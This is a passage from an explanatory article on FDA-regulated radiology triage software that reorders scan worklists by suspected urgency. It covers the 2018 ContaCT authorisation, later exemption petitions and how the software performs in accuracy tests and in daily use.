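# Computer-aided triage software that reorders radiology worklists by suspected urgency

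## How triage software changes the order in which scans are read

Radiology triage software analyses medical scans as soon as they leave the scanner and flags those that may show an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the head or a blocked brain artery. A flagged scan moves up the radiologist's reading list, or a specialist receives a message about it. The software does not make the diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the first such product onto the market in February 2018 and created a device class for it, "radiological computer aided triage and notification", or CADt. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) report in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* that the agency has since cleared more than 87 such products.

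### One head CT, from scanner to treatment

A patient might come to an emergency department with a sudden headache and a weak arm. The doctor orders a CT scan of the head without contrast dye, the usual first check for intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), which is bleeding inside the skull. A technologist runs the scan, the images go to the hospital's image archive, and the scan joins the worklist, the queue of scans to be read. It stays there until a radiologist opens it, sees blood, phones the treating team and then finishes the written report. The team lowers the patient's blood pressure, reverses any blood thinner or calls a surgeon.

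Triage software works on a copy of the images while the scan waits in the queue. It can shorten the time between the scan entering the worklist and a radiologist opening it. If the alert goes straight to the doctor who will treat the patient, it can also reach that doctor before a radiologist has read the scan and phoned. The software doesn't shorten the journey to hospital, the scan itself, a transfer to another hospital or the preparation of a treatment room. The analysis also takes time, and if it is still running when a radiologist opens the scan, the patient doesn't benefit.

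ContaCT, which the FDA permitted in 2018, looks for large-vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage of a major brain artery. The FDA's decision summary, online as Innolitics' *DEN170073* (2018), cites a median of 202 minutes from the first symptoms to the reopening of the artery for patients who went directly to a hospital able to remove the clot, and 311.5 minutes for those who went elsewhere first. In 44 LVO cases from the maker's own test, the radiologist called a specialist an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan, while the software sent its message after an average of 7.3 minutes. The wait between scan and call, which the software aims to shorten, is therefore roughly a fifth to a third of the time from symptoms to reopening. This estimate compares different groups of patients, and only 85 of the 300 reports in the test recorded the time of a call. The FDA wrote that, after the message, it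 is up to the regional health system to get the patient into the treatment room.

Studies put their clocks at different points on this path, so the same software can look very effective or nearly useless:

- Wait time runs from the scan's entry into the worklist until a radiologist first opens it. This is the interval that a change of order acts on directly.
- Turnaround time runs until the report is finished. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, started the clock at the end of the scan and stopped it at the first preliminary report. Other studies choose other points.
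- Door-to-puncture time runs from the patient's arrival at hospital until a doctor punctures an artery to remove a clot. Of these measures it alone reaches as far as treatment.

Turnaround time is the easiest measure to collect, but radiologists often phone in an urgent finding before they finish the report, so the team may already be acting on it by the time the report is recorded. The timestamps are also less accurate than they look. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues had to drop 5,327 of their 16,579 scans because the report appeared to precede the scan. Staff had entered the scan's completion time by hand, while the computer logged the report time automatically.

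### How a worklist is ordered without software

Many departments read scans in order of arrival, according to the 2020 simulation study *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. A scan with a dangerous finding therefore waits about as long as a normal one. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes this pattern at a hospital that read chest X-rays in arrival order.

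Ordering doctors can mark a request as urgent, but the labels are often missing or vague. Doctors write "critical", "ASAP" or "STAT" (medical shorthand for "immediately"), and nobody has defined which comes first. Cellina, Cè and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, add that the emergency doctor's priority does not always match what the images show. Doctors assign the priority from symptoms, before there are any images, so it can hardly match the findings reliably.

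A worried doctor can also correct the order of the list by phoning the radiologist to ask for a particular scan to be read now. The radiologist then puts down the current scan, and these interruptions slow the whole list. Most calls are medical questions. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, from 2018, cites workflow studies in which someone interrupted the radiologist every 4 to 12 minutes in business hours, and an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift. At the higher rate, *The Radiology Virtual Reading Room* estimates, an on-call radiologist can expect two or three interruptions during one routine CT of the abdomen and pelvis.

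How much software can add depends on how well these older methods already work. It can do little for a patient whose doctor suspects a bleed and phones the reading room, and most for one whose scan request looks routine. Pulmonary embolism (PE), a clot in the arteries of the lungs, sometimes turns up by chance on a scan ordered for another reason, such as a cancer check. Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, report that the median time to diagnosis of such incidental clots at one cancer centre fell from 7,714 minutes, more than five days, to 87. Savings on that scale are unlikely for scans already labelled urgent. Calculations that compare the software with pure arrival order, as Mastrianni and colleagues do, therefore probably overstate the gain at a hospital whose doctors mark urgency well.

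Reordering saves time only when scans are waiting to be read. At the University of Chicago's hospital, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues found that reports on scans showing pulmonary embolism were ready 22 minutes sooner during working hours after the software was installed. On nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer scans arrived, they found no significant time saving.

### A mark, a new order or a message

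The least intrusive products mark scans on the worklist and let the radiologist decide what order to read them in. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which the FDA cleared in 2021, takes about 20 seconds to check a chest X-ray for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and for fluid around the lung. According to the clearance file that Innolitics republishes, the product then shows either "flag" or a blank beside each scan, sends no alert, and does not change the order of the queue.

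Other products reorder the list automatically. Annalise Enterprise, which the FDA (2026) cleared in March for signs of a recent stroke on head CT, notifies the hospital's image and order system, which then moves the scan up. Every scan it passes waits longer, even though, as the maker stresses, the product never lowers a scan's existing priority label. The FDA lists this delay among the risks of the whole class of products.

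Hospitals that reorder their worklists also decide whether the radiologist breaks off the current scan when a flagged one arrives or finishes it first. A hospital with several triage products can put all flagged scans at the front in order of arrival, or rank them by condition, so that a suspected large vessel occlusion goes ahead of a suspected haemorrhage. Mastrianni and colleagues note that no universal standard exists.

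Triage software seems to shorten turnaround time more when it moves urgent scans up the worklist than when it only marks them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that, in a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, active reordering cut turnaround time by 43.7% and passive notification cut it by 7.6%. The comparison is between studies, so the hospitals that chose reordering may have had longer queues to begin with. Still, one would expect a gap that wide if busy radiologists often pass over the marks.

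Triage software can leave the worklist unchanged and send a message directly to a specialist's phone, as ContaCT did for LVO. The person who can remove the clot is a neurovascular specialist. Under the usual procedure, the FDA explained in its announcement, patients wait for a radiologist to review the images and notify that specialist. Moving the scan to the top of the list would have shortened the wait, but the specialist would still have depended on the radiologist's notification. A direct message lets the specialist look at the scan before the radiologist has finished, or even started, reading it.

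This design also made the product easier to defend. If ContaCT misses a blockage, no message goes out and the radiologist finds it during the usual reading, so the patient is no worse off than without the software. If it raises a false alarm, a specialist loses a few minutes looking at a normal scan. The FDA accepted both arguments in its decision summary. They apply less well to software that reorders the worklist, because a missed case can end up behind flagged scans that arrived after it.

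The three forms sometimes overlap in practice. For example, Rapid NCCT Stroke, which checks head CTs for intracranial hemorrhage and large vessel occlusion, can notify users through the image archive, by email or on a mobile device.

### The target conditions and the value of a minute

Speed matters greatly in large vessel occlusion (LVO) because brain tissue dies while the clot stays in place. The FDA's summary cites an estimate by Meretoja and colleagues that each minute saved between onset and treatment brings an average of 4.2 days of extra healthy life. *Guidelines for the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke Published* (Practical Neurology, 2026) reports that the current American stroke guideline emphasises rapid restoration of blood flow and streamlined imaging.

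ICH is also an emergency, because a fresh bleed can grow in the first hours. But the label covers everything from a large bleed that needs surgery to a thin, old one that a doctor will only monitor, and the flag looks the same for both.

Pulmonary embolism (PE) varies even more in urgency. A large clot in a main lung artery can kill within hours, while a small one in an outer branch may need only tablets. Among the 1,060 scans with PE that Thompson, Fergus and colleagues collected after their hospital installed the software, 19% showed a clot in a main artery and another 19% showed one in the smallest branches that radiologists distinguish. The clot was chronic in 14%. The average time saved includes all these patients, but only some of them can have benefited much.

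The urgency of a pneumothorax varies just as widely. A tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and the other lung, needs immediate treatment, while a small, stable one often heals under observation. A product for screening mammograms, whose clearance Innolitics also republishes, is at the least urgent end of the class. It moves suspicious mammograms up the list, which may spare a woman days of worry, but her treatment doesn't depend on having them read minutes sooner.

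### Right and wrong flags in 1,000 scans

The benefit of reordering scans depends on which ones the software moves. The table shows a hypothetical set of 1,000 CT scans of the lung arteries, using the accuracy that Aidoc, a maker of triage software, reported to the FDA for its pulmonary embolism (PE) product. It assumes that 15% of the scans show a clot, the share that Thompson, Fergus and colleagues found in Chicago.

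| | Shows PE | Does not show PE | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 136 | 86 | 222 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 764 | 778 |
| All scans | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of scans that show the condition (150 of 1,000, or 15%). Sensitivity is the share of those scans that the software flags (136 of 150, or about 91%). The software misses the other 14. Specificity is the share of scans without the condition that the software does not flag (764 of 850, or about 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that show the condition (136 of 222, or 61%).

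Sensitivity and specificity describe the software, at least as a first approximation. Positive predictive value depends on the patients as well. With prevalence written as π, sensitivity as Se and specificity as Sp, it is

PPV = Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)).

If only 2% of scans show a clot, the same product flags 18 scans with clots and 99 without. Its positive predictive value falls to about 15%, or roughly one clot for every seven flagged scans. A flag then gives the radiologist much less reason to hurry, even though the software is as accurate as before.

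Prevalence also depends on which scans are counted. The radiologists in Chicago read many kinds of scans besides those of the lung arteries, and only 0.3% of all the scans in their queue showed PE. Aidoc's product never analyses the other scans, so they add no false alarms, but they make up most of the scans that a flagged scan moves ahead of.

### What a flag leaves to the radiologist

Triage software is easy to confuse with two older kinds of product, detection software, which marks a spot on the image that may be abnormal, and diagnostic software, which characterises a lesion, for instance by how likely it is to be cancer. The FDA regulates each separately, and its guidance on computer-assisted detection devices lists diagnostic and triage products under their own rules. The triage rule, which the agency codified in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification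 Software* (2020), forbids the product to point to a location in the image or to remove any scan from the queue.

A radiologist who opens a head CT flagged for a suspected bleed therefore has to look for the bleed unaided. Radiologists are not supposed to infer anything from the absence of a flag, and the label of Annalise Enterprise warns users not to treat it as ruling out a stroke. But 98% of the unflagged scans in the table above are free of PE, and a radiologist who works with such a product for months will notice that unflagged scans are rarely positive.

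Any study of this software has to establish how much time it saves, and whether flagged patients get treatment sooner or only have their scans opened sooner. Moving flagged scans forward makes other patients wait longer. Most of them can wait safely, but some have an urgent condition that the software missed or that no installed software looks for, such as a bleed in a hospital that bought a product only for large vessel occlusion (LVO). When one of these patients is harmed by the delay, responsibility has to fall on the radiologist who read the scan late, the hospital that let software set the order, or the company that sold the software.

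## What the FDA authorised in 2018 and what it asks of later devices

The FDA first had to weigh faster alerts against delays for other patients in September 2017, when Viz.ai asked to market ContaCT. Because no similar product existed, American law put ContaCT by default in class III, the highest of three risk classes, which requires full premarket approval. Viz.ai instead filed a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place a new device of low to moderate risk in a lower class. The FDA agreed on 13 February 2018 and put ContaCT in class II, where devices must meet requirements written for their type, called special controls. In January 2020 it added this classification to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080.

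The FDA wrote this rule for a product that sent messages without changing the worklist, but the rule covers every later triage product, including those that reorder a worklist.

### What Viz.ai tested

ContaCT analyses CT angiograms, which are scans taken with contrast dye to show the arteries. According to the decision summary that Innolitics republishes, the software removes the skull from the image, identifies the large vessels and measures how far the dye runs along them. If the dye-filled length is shorter than a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, it sends a message to the specialist.

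Viz.ai tested its software on 300 stored angiograms from two American sites. About half showed a blockage in a large vessel (a large-vessel occlusion). Neuroradiologists judged which scans showed a blockage, and when they disagreed, a colleague gave another opinion and the majority decided. Sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%). Both beat goals set in advance, but the FDA redacted the goals from the public file, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

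Because half the scans in the test set were positive, about nine in ten messages would have been right. If only one angiogram in ten showed a blockage, this share, the positive predictive value, would fall to 48%.

The company could also leave out scans of poor technical quality. Reasons included metal artefacts, missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 millimetres, an incomplete skull and dye that had not reached the arteries in time. In a hospital, the software filters out unsuitable scans automatically. If a patient's blockage is on one of these scans, the software sends no message, but the 87.8% doesn't count the patient as a missed case.

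The comparison of times uses only 44 of the 300 scans, those that showed a blockage the software had flagged and for which a radiologist had recorded the time of the call. The median time from scan to notification was 51.5 minutes by phone and 5.6 minutes by software. The software's notification came first in 42 of the 44 cases, by as much as 206 minutes. The radiologist's call was never more than about 13 minutes ahead.

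The average saving was 51.4 minutes. The published confidence interval, 36.3 to 58.7 minutes, is probably a mistake, because it isn't centred on the average and its upper end equals the average phone time. The spread of the two sets of times suggests an interval nearer 39 to 64 minutes. Either way, the saving is large for these 44 patients.

It is less clear how far this saving applies to other patients. The software sent no message for about 18 of the roughly 150 blockages in the test set, so those patients would have gained nothing. Counting them as zero lowers the average saving to about 45 minutes, even if the 44 cases are otherwise typical. They may not be, because about two thirds of the roughly 130 scans in which the software found a blockage had no recorded call to compare with. At some hospitals the stroke team looks at the images itself while the patient is still in the scanner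 room. The radiologist may then have no call to make, and the software would have saved little time.

The phone and software times also measured different things. The phone times came from real shifts, while the software times came from the accuracy test and ended when the software sent the message. Nobody measured how long a specialist took to open it, so a message left unread for twenty minutes would still have entered the average as a notification within minutes.

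The FDA acknowledged in the summary that the choice of cases may have biased the result, but assumed that so large a difference would outweigh any such bias. That assumption is reasonable support for the claim that the message usually arrives before the call, but weaker support for the figure of 51 minutes. The agency also cited some outside evidence for the length of the ordinary wait, an average of 66 minutes to notification in the published literature.

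Viz.ai did not measure whether anyone was treated sooner. The FDA instead relied on published research showing that clot removal works better the earlier it happens, and reasoned that telling the specialist earlier should help. In the FDA press announcement, Robert Ochs, then acting deputy director for radiological health, said the software could benefit patients by reducing the time to treatment. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if treatment is delayed because the specialist arrives late.

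Viz.ai did not compare how doctors read scans with and without ContaCT. The FDA did not require such a study because ContaCT gives no diagnostic output beyond the notification. Viz.ai and many later companies therefore avoided the most expensive part of testing a radiology product.

### The definition, clause by clause

The FDA's final order defines triage software by what it does and what it must not do. Each clause fits ContaCT closely, but some fit later products less well.

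- **It notifies a designated list of clinicians that time-sensitive images are available for review.** The list can include people other than radiologists. For ContaCT it consisted of neurovascular specialists whom the hospital had authorised beforehand. They could preview compressed images on a phone, but had to look at the full images on a diagnostic screen before making any decision about care.
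- **It does not mark, highlight or direct attention to a location in the image.** The radiologist still searches unaided, but now with a particular suspicion in mind.
- **It does not remove cases from the reading queue.** The clause puts no limit on how long a scan may wait, or on how many later scans may overtake it.
- **It operates in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for all cases.** ContaCT did this literally, because it never touched the worklist.

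The last clause is hard to apply to software that reorders the list. Radiologists still read every scan, but the software influences when they read it. If the standard of care includes the order in which a department reads its scans, the software changes that standard rather than running alongside it. The FDA has still cleared such products, so it evidently interprets the clause as protecting the reading of scans and not its timing.

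### Five risks with the same answer

In the same order the FDA named five risks to health from this type of software:

1. The software fails to prioritise a scan that shows the condition, and the patient gets late or wrong care.
2. Flags on some patients' scans push back the review of other patients' scans.
3. A hospital uses the software on patients, scanners or scan settings for which it was not made, and clinicians get inappropriate alerts.
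4. The software breaks down and gives a late result, a wrong one or none.
5. Clinicians treat the flag as a diagnosis.

The FDA set the same two measures, identically worded, against each of the five risks: certain design and testing activities, and certain information in the labelling.

Under the testing requirements, a maker must describe its algorithm and the algorithm's limits, fix the test protocol in advance, report stand-alone accuracy and document the software, including a hazard analysis. It must also show that the product provides "effective triage". The test set must contain enough scans from important subgroups, such as different scanner types or patients with related diseases, to give a usable accuracy figure for each. The maker must state on the label which patients and users the product is for, what training users need, which scanners the product works with and when it may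 fail, and must summarise the test results with their statistical uncertainty.

These measures suit most of the risks reasonably well. An accuracy test shows how often the software misses the condition, and a label can warn a hospital not to use the product on the wrong scanner. But the second risk, delay to other patients, depends on the hospital. The delay grows with the number of scans waiting and the number of flags, and shrinks with each extra radiologist on duty. A test on stored scans has no queue, so it can't measure this delay.

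The FDA's example of effective triage is a shorter time to review for the prioritised images. A maker can meet it without reporting how much longer patients wait when their scans are moved back. The rule also calls for an "appropriate measure" of clinical effectiveness, which lets the agency's reviewers ask for more but doesn't oblige them to.

Special controls can include postmarket surveillance and patient registries, as the FDA (2025) explains in *Exemption From Premarket Notification*, a notice about a later petition. The agency could therefore have chosen stronger controls, such as requiring makers to collect wait times for flagged and unflagged scans at the first hospitals to install a product. It had little reason to do so for ContaCT. In its benefit-risk assessment, the FDA called the delay to other patients a minor risk because the software ran alongside usual care. But the same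 two controls now cover products that continually reorder scans.

### From one product to a class

Once the class existed, other makers could use the 510(k) route instead of filing a De Novo request. Under 510(k), the FDA checks that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Later devices must still meet the special controls, but their makers don't have to show that patients are treated sooner. ContaCT, the first device in the class, had not shown this either.

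The class grew quickly on these terms, to more than 87 products according to a 2025 count by Mastrianni and colleagues. The FDA sorts them under two product codes: QAS, which it gave to ContaCT, and QFM, for prioritisation software. The same special controls apply to both. Triage is one part of a larger market. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (2026) that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices of all kinds through the 510(k) programme in 2025.

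Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, gave American hospitals a financial reason to buy ContaCT. Its hospital payment rule for fiscal year 2021 granted an add-on payment of up to $1,040 for each patient on whom a hospital used the software. To qualify, Viz.ai had to persuade Medicare that ContaCT was a substantial clinical improvement over existing care, a different test from the one the FDA applies in a 510(k) review.

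The early products each looked for a single condition, but makers have since moved towards software that looks for many. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, writes in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that it holds nine FDA clearances covering 13 indications on chest X-rays and head CTs. The company says radiologists in Sydney or London can use tools that check for hundreds of findings in under 90 seconds.

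Checking for more findings leaves fewer untargeted urgent cases (patients whose condition no installed software looks for) but produces more false flags. If a product checked for ten conditions with a specificity of 90% for each, and its errors were independent, it would flag 65% of the scans that show none of the ten. When most scans carry a flag, the worklist is hardly sorted unless the hospital also ranks the conditions by urgency.

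### The 2021 proposal

Makers have to file a 510(k) for each new product, and the government has twice considered dropping this requirement. The first time was in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, proposed permanently exempting 83 types of class II device and one unclassified type from premarket review, a list that extended far beyond radiology. HHS explained its reasoning in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*.

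The department argued mainly from cost, citing a 2010 survey in which companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at about $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-related activities. The companies that answered mostly had innovative products that needed clinical data, so the figures are probably too high. HHS replied that even a tenth of the amount would be a barrier to new firms, and that the barrier was unjustified if the review did not make devices safer.

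HHS examined 13 pandemic policies under which the FDA had relaxed its requirements, including one for imaging systems. These policies covered 184 device types that would normally need a 510(k). HHS counted the reports on each type from November 2010 to November 2020 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. About 60% of the types had fewer than 100 reports, and HHS treated a lack of reports as a sign that review was unnecessary.

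HHS and FDA withdrew the proposal on 16 April 2021, three months after its publication and under a new administration. They had found no evidence that HHS had consulted or even told the FDA before publishing it. The list included a type of ventilator for use at home, and some product codes did not match their descriptions. They concluded that the proposal lacked adequate scientific support. Even many of the companies that stood to save money opposed it, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

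A count of reported harms would be an especially poor guide to the safety of triage software. If a patient with an unflagged bleed waits an extra half hour behind five flagged scans, nothing has malfunctioned, and the radiologist who opens the scan sees only that it is late. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, made a similar point about errors in general in its comments on the later petition. It wrote that radiologists who disagree with the software rarely interrupt their work to report the error to MAUDE, and instead put their own conclusion in the patient's report and move on.

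### Harrison.ai's petition

In a second, narrower and better-prepared attempt, the regulatory consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai on 22 October 2025. It requested a partial exemption from the 510(k) requirement for four types of radiology software: triage, detection, diagnosis, and combined detection and diagnosis. Under the proposal, a company that already had a clearance for triage software could sell further triage products without a new 510(k). A company with a clearance for any one of the other three types could do the same for further products of all three.

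In return, the company would have to monitor its products after sale, allow hospitals to export the results, put the instructions inside the user interface, and sell only to sites that trained their staff on the product. The existing special controls would still apply, but the FDA would no longer check before sale that the product met them. In principle, a company with clearance for software that flags pneumothorax on chest X-rays could have started selling software that flags brain haemorrhage on CT without first showing the FDA any test results.

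Harrison.ai argued that the present system keeps useful software from American patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company complained that makers often cut down their products for the American market and seek clearance for only a few narrow tasks. It also cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and an estimate that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States.

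The shortage of radiologists is a stronger argument for software that helps them read faster than for triage software, which doesn't reduce the number of scans to read. The shortage makes the queue longer, so reordering can save flagged patients more time, but it also lengthens the wait for everyone whose scan moves back.

The FDA had 180 days from receiving the petition to answer it, or the law would have treated the exemption as granted. The agency asked for public comments by 27 February 2026 and received more than 45, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Most opposed the exemption, Carey reports. Harrison.ai counts 48 comments and stresses that commenters broadly agreed about a gap between the United States and other countries. Both accounts can be true, since a radiologist may want more products and still want the FDA to check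 them first.

The Radiological Society of North America asked the agency to refuse the exemption (RSNA, 2026). It objected mainly that success with one product does not predict success with the next. Accuracy depends on the training data, the patients, the kind of scan and how common the disease is, so software that performs well at one hospital may do much worse at another. RSNA also warned that radiology AI can fail silently, and named inappropriate triage as an example. It argued that because surveillance after sale is still underdeveloped, the exemption would remove the only systematic check by anyone other than the maker.

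The American College of Radiology listed ten sets of recommendations in case the FDA wanted to grant a modified exemption, and did not ask for an outright refusal. It worried that companies might seek an easy clearance just to qualify for the exemption with harder products, so it proposed that the earlier clearance be for a similar technology, a similar kind of scan and a related part of the body. It also wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry that compares a product's performance across hospitals. Such a registry could in principle record wait times too, though the College wanted it for tracking performance and detecting drift.

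Its members also feared that, without premarket review, responsibility for making sure a product is safe would pass from the FDA and the maker to the hospital and the radiologist, who would not be paid for the work. A large teaching hospital might manage this, but a small practice would have to take the maker's word. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, which are the main public source of information on how these products perform.

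### The denial of April 2026

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency argued that granting the exemption would not be in the public interest and would exceed its legal powers. Carey gives the fullest account of the 16-page letter.

Like RSNA, the FDA rejected the idea that a company's clearance for one product shows that its next product can be trusted. It reasoned that a company that has gathered suitable scans and a reliable reference standard for one condition may not know how to do so for another. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every 510(k) it later cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing. Many of those makers already had an earlier clearance. Harrison.ai argues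 instead that if every application fails at first, the fault may lie in the agency's expectations.

The figure isn't conclusive on its own. A hold pauses the review while the maker answers questions, which can be about a serious flaw in the test or a missing table. Carey doesn't name the product code, so the figure may not describe triage software at all. It still counts against the petition's premise, because it shows that experienced makers regularly submit tests that the FDA finds inadequate. Under the exemption, nobody outside the company would have looked at those tests before the product went on sale.

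The agency also objected that each company would have judged its own product's risks and written its own plan for monitoring them, which the FDA would have had no way to assess. It did not accept that radiologists would readily notice when a changed product had become less safe. Being able to notice such changes readily is one of the conditions the FDA considers for an exemption.

The FDA pointed to predetermined change control plans as an alternative, in which a maker describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out those updates without a new application each time. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve its problem, because a product with many findings would still need the same evidence. RSNA would make the plans compulsory, with added safeguards and a channel for radiologists to report problems directly to the FDA.

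Harrison.ai has since supported changes to the evidence that the FDA requires. One would let accuracy tests of the software alone replace studies in which many radiologists read many scans with and without it. This would make little difference to triage products like ContaCT, which reached the market without such a study. Another would count faster workflow as a clinical benefit in its own right, alongside accuracy. The FDA came close to doing this for triage software in 2018, when it accepted that alerting the specialist earlier showed effective triage, without requiring direct evidence of the effect on treatment.

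## Accuracy on stored scans and in daily use

The main evidence behind most triage clearances comes from standalone tests, which measure the accuracy of the software alone. The maker collects stored scans, asks experts to decide which show the condition, runs the finished software on them all and compares its flags with the experts' answers.

### Inside a standalone test

Aidoc tested its software for pulmonary embolism (PE) on 499 scans. Sensitivity was 94.9% (95% confidence interval 91.0% to 97.4%) and specificity was 94.0% (90.6% to 96.5%). *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the product in daily use, reports these results. The percentages are consistent with 203 correct flags among 214 scans with a clot and 17 false flags among 285 scans without one.

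The confidence interval shows how much the result might have changed by chance if Aidoc had drawn other scans from the same source. For sensitivity (Se), it extends on each side by roughly

1.96 × √(Se × (1 − Se) / n),

where n is the number of scans that show the condition. With 214 such scans, this comes to about 3 percentage points. Makers therefore have good reason to fill a test set with positive scans. In Aidoc's set 43% showed a clot, compared with 10.7% in the hospitals that Mansuri and colleagues studied. At that rate Aidoc would have needed about 2,000 consecutive scans to find 214 clots.

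A well-made test of this kind shows whether the software can detect the condition and how often it errs. If the set is large enough, it also shows which scanners or types of patient lead to the most errors. But the confidence interval doesn't account for differences in equipment, patients and scan settings at another hospital.

A test on stored scans can't show that anyone is treated sooner, because the scans aren't waiting in a queue, but makers can time the software itself. Brainomix reported that its software for large-vessel occlusion (LVO) sent its notification within 86 to 178 seconds, against a goal of 3.5 minutes, according to Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*. Those times would be the same at a hospital where radiologists open these scans after two minutes and at one where they take an hour, although only the second could save much time.

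### Average accuracy and the share of flags that are right

Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA averaged the accuracy figures in the agency's public 510(k) summaries. Twelve LVO products had a mean sensitivity of 0.924 and a mean specificity of 0.914. For 12 intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) products, the means were 0.936 and 0.934.

These averages cover only products that passed, each tested on scans its maker had chosen. The summaries for the ICH products also don't give accuracy by type of bleed, so a hospital can't tell from them whether the software finds a thin bleed at the edge of the brain as reliably as a large one in the middle.

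The table applies the LVO averages to 1,000 CT angiograms at three levels of prevalence, using the formula for positive predictive value given earlier.

| Share of scans with LVO | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 115 | 75 | 61% |
| 5.7% | 53 | 81 | 39% |
| 2% | 18 | 84 | 18% |

Mastrianni and colleagues took the 12.5% from a study in which 95 of 760 angiograms showed a blockage. The 5.7% comes from the 2022 study *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, in which 220 of 3,851 patients in a large stroke network had a blockage in one of the two arteries that most products cover. The 2% is hypothetical, but a hospital that orders an angiogram for every patient with dizziness or vague weakness could plausibly come near it. The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row. The specialist gets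 about as many messages in each case, but at 2% more than four in five of them are false alarms.

Small differences in specificity can produce many more false alarms. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, from 2022, tested two LVO products on the same 253 scans, of which 29 showed a blockage. RAPID LVO had a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 0.45, compared with 0.76, 0.98 and 0.85 for CINA LVO. RAPID found about four more blockages than CINA and raised about 28 more false alarms. A stroke team might well accept the extra false alarms, since a missed blockage can leave a patient without the use of an arm, but a radiologist with a long worklist might not, because every false flag also pushes other scans back.

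### Blocked arteries the software was not built to find

In April 2022 the FDA warned doctors that some might be misusing software for large vessel occlusion (LVO). It cautioned in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) that a product may not cover all the arteries of the brain, that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and that performance in practice may not match the data submitted before sale.

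Kunst and colleagues (2023) quantified these concerns in an FDA-funded study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification*. They examined consecutive CT angiograms of patients for whom staff had called a stroke alarm, at two stroke centres that used different products. They used the original radiology report as the reference standard.

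The products work best in the internal carotid artery, which carries blood from the neck into the brain, and in M1, the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery. M1 divides into branches called M2. The widest group in the table adds other arteries near the base of the brain, including those that supply the back of the brain.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans without a software result | 79 | 20 |
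| Maker's sensitivity and specificity | 97% and 95.6% | 87.8% and 89.6% |
| Sensitivity in practice, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity in practice, internal carotid and M1 | 91.9% | 97.9% |
| Sensitivity with M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity with all these arteries | 59.9% | 59.4% |

Hospital B's software did slightly better in the two main arteries than its maker had reported, with figures identical to those of the ContaCT test. Hospital A's software had a sensitivity about 12 percentage points lower than its maker had reported. The American College of Radiology (2023), some of whose members took part in the study, described both products' sensitivity in the larger vessels as similar to their makers' figures, which seems generous for hospital A's software.

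The drop in the last two rows isn't a malfunction if the maker didn't design the software for those arteries. Brainomix's clearance, for example, covers only M1 and the end of the internal carotid. But M2 blockages are common. In the stroke network mentioned above, 138 patients had a blockage in the first part of M2, compared with 220 in the internal carotid or M1. If a hospital's software doesn't cover M2, patients with M2 blockages are untargeted urgent cases, even though the hospital bought the software to find blocked brain arteries.

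The software seems to detect blockages less well in arteries at the back of the brain. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found one study that tested these arteries, by Mellander and colleagues, in which the software detected none of the blockages. The confidence interval for the detection rate extends to 20%, so the number of cases was probably small.

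Hospital A also had no software result for 11% of its scans. As with ContaCT, a standalone test that leaves out poor-quality scans doesn't count blockages on those scans as missed.

Later studies have not narrowed the range much. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of four widely sold product lines, reports sensitivities of 78% to 97% and specificities of 74% to 97% for the main arteries. Some of the studies it covers came from vendors.

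### Bleeding in the head

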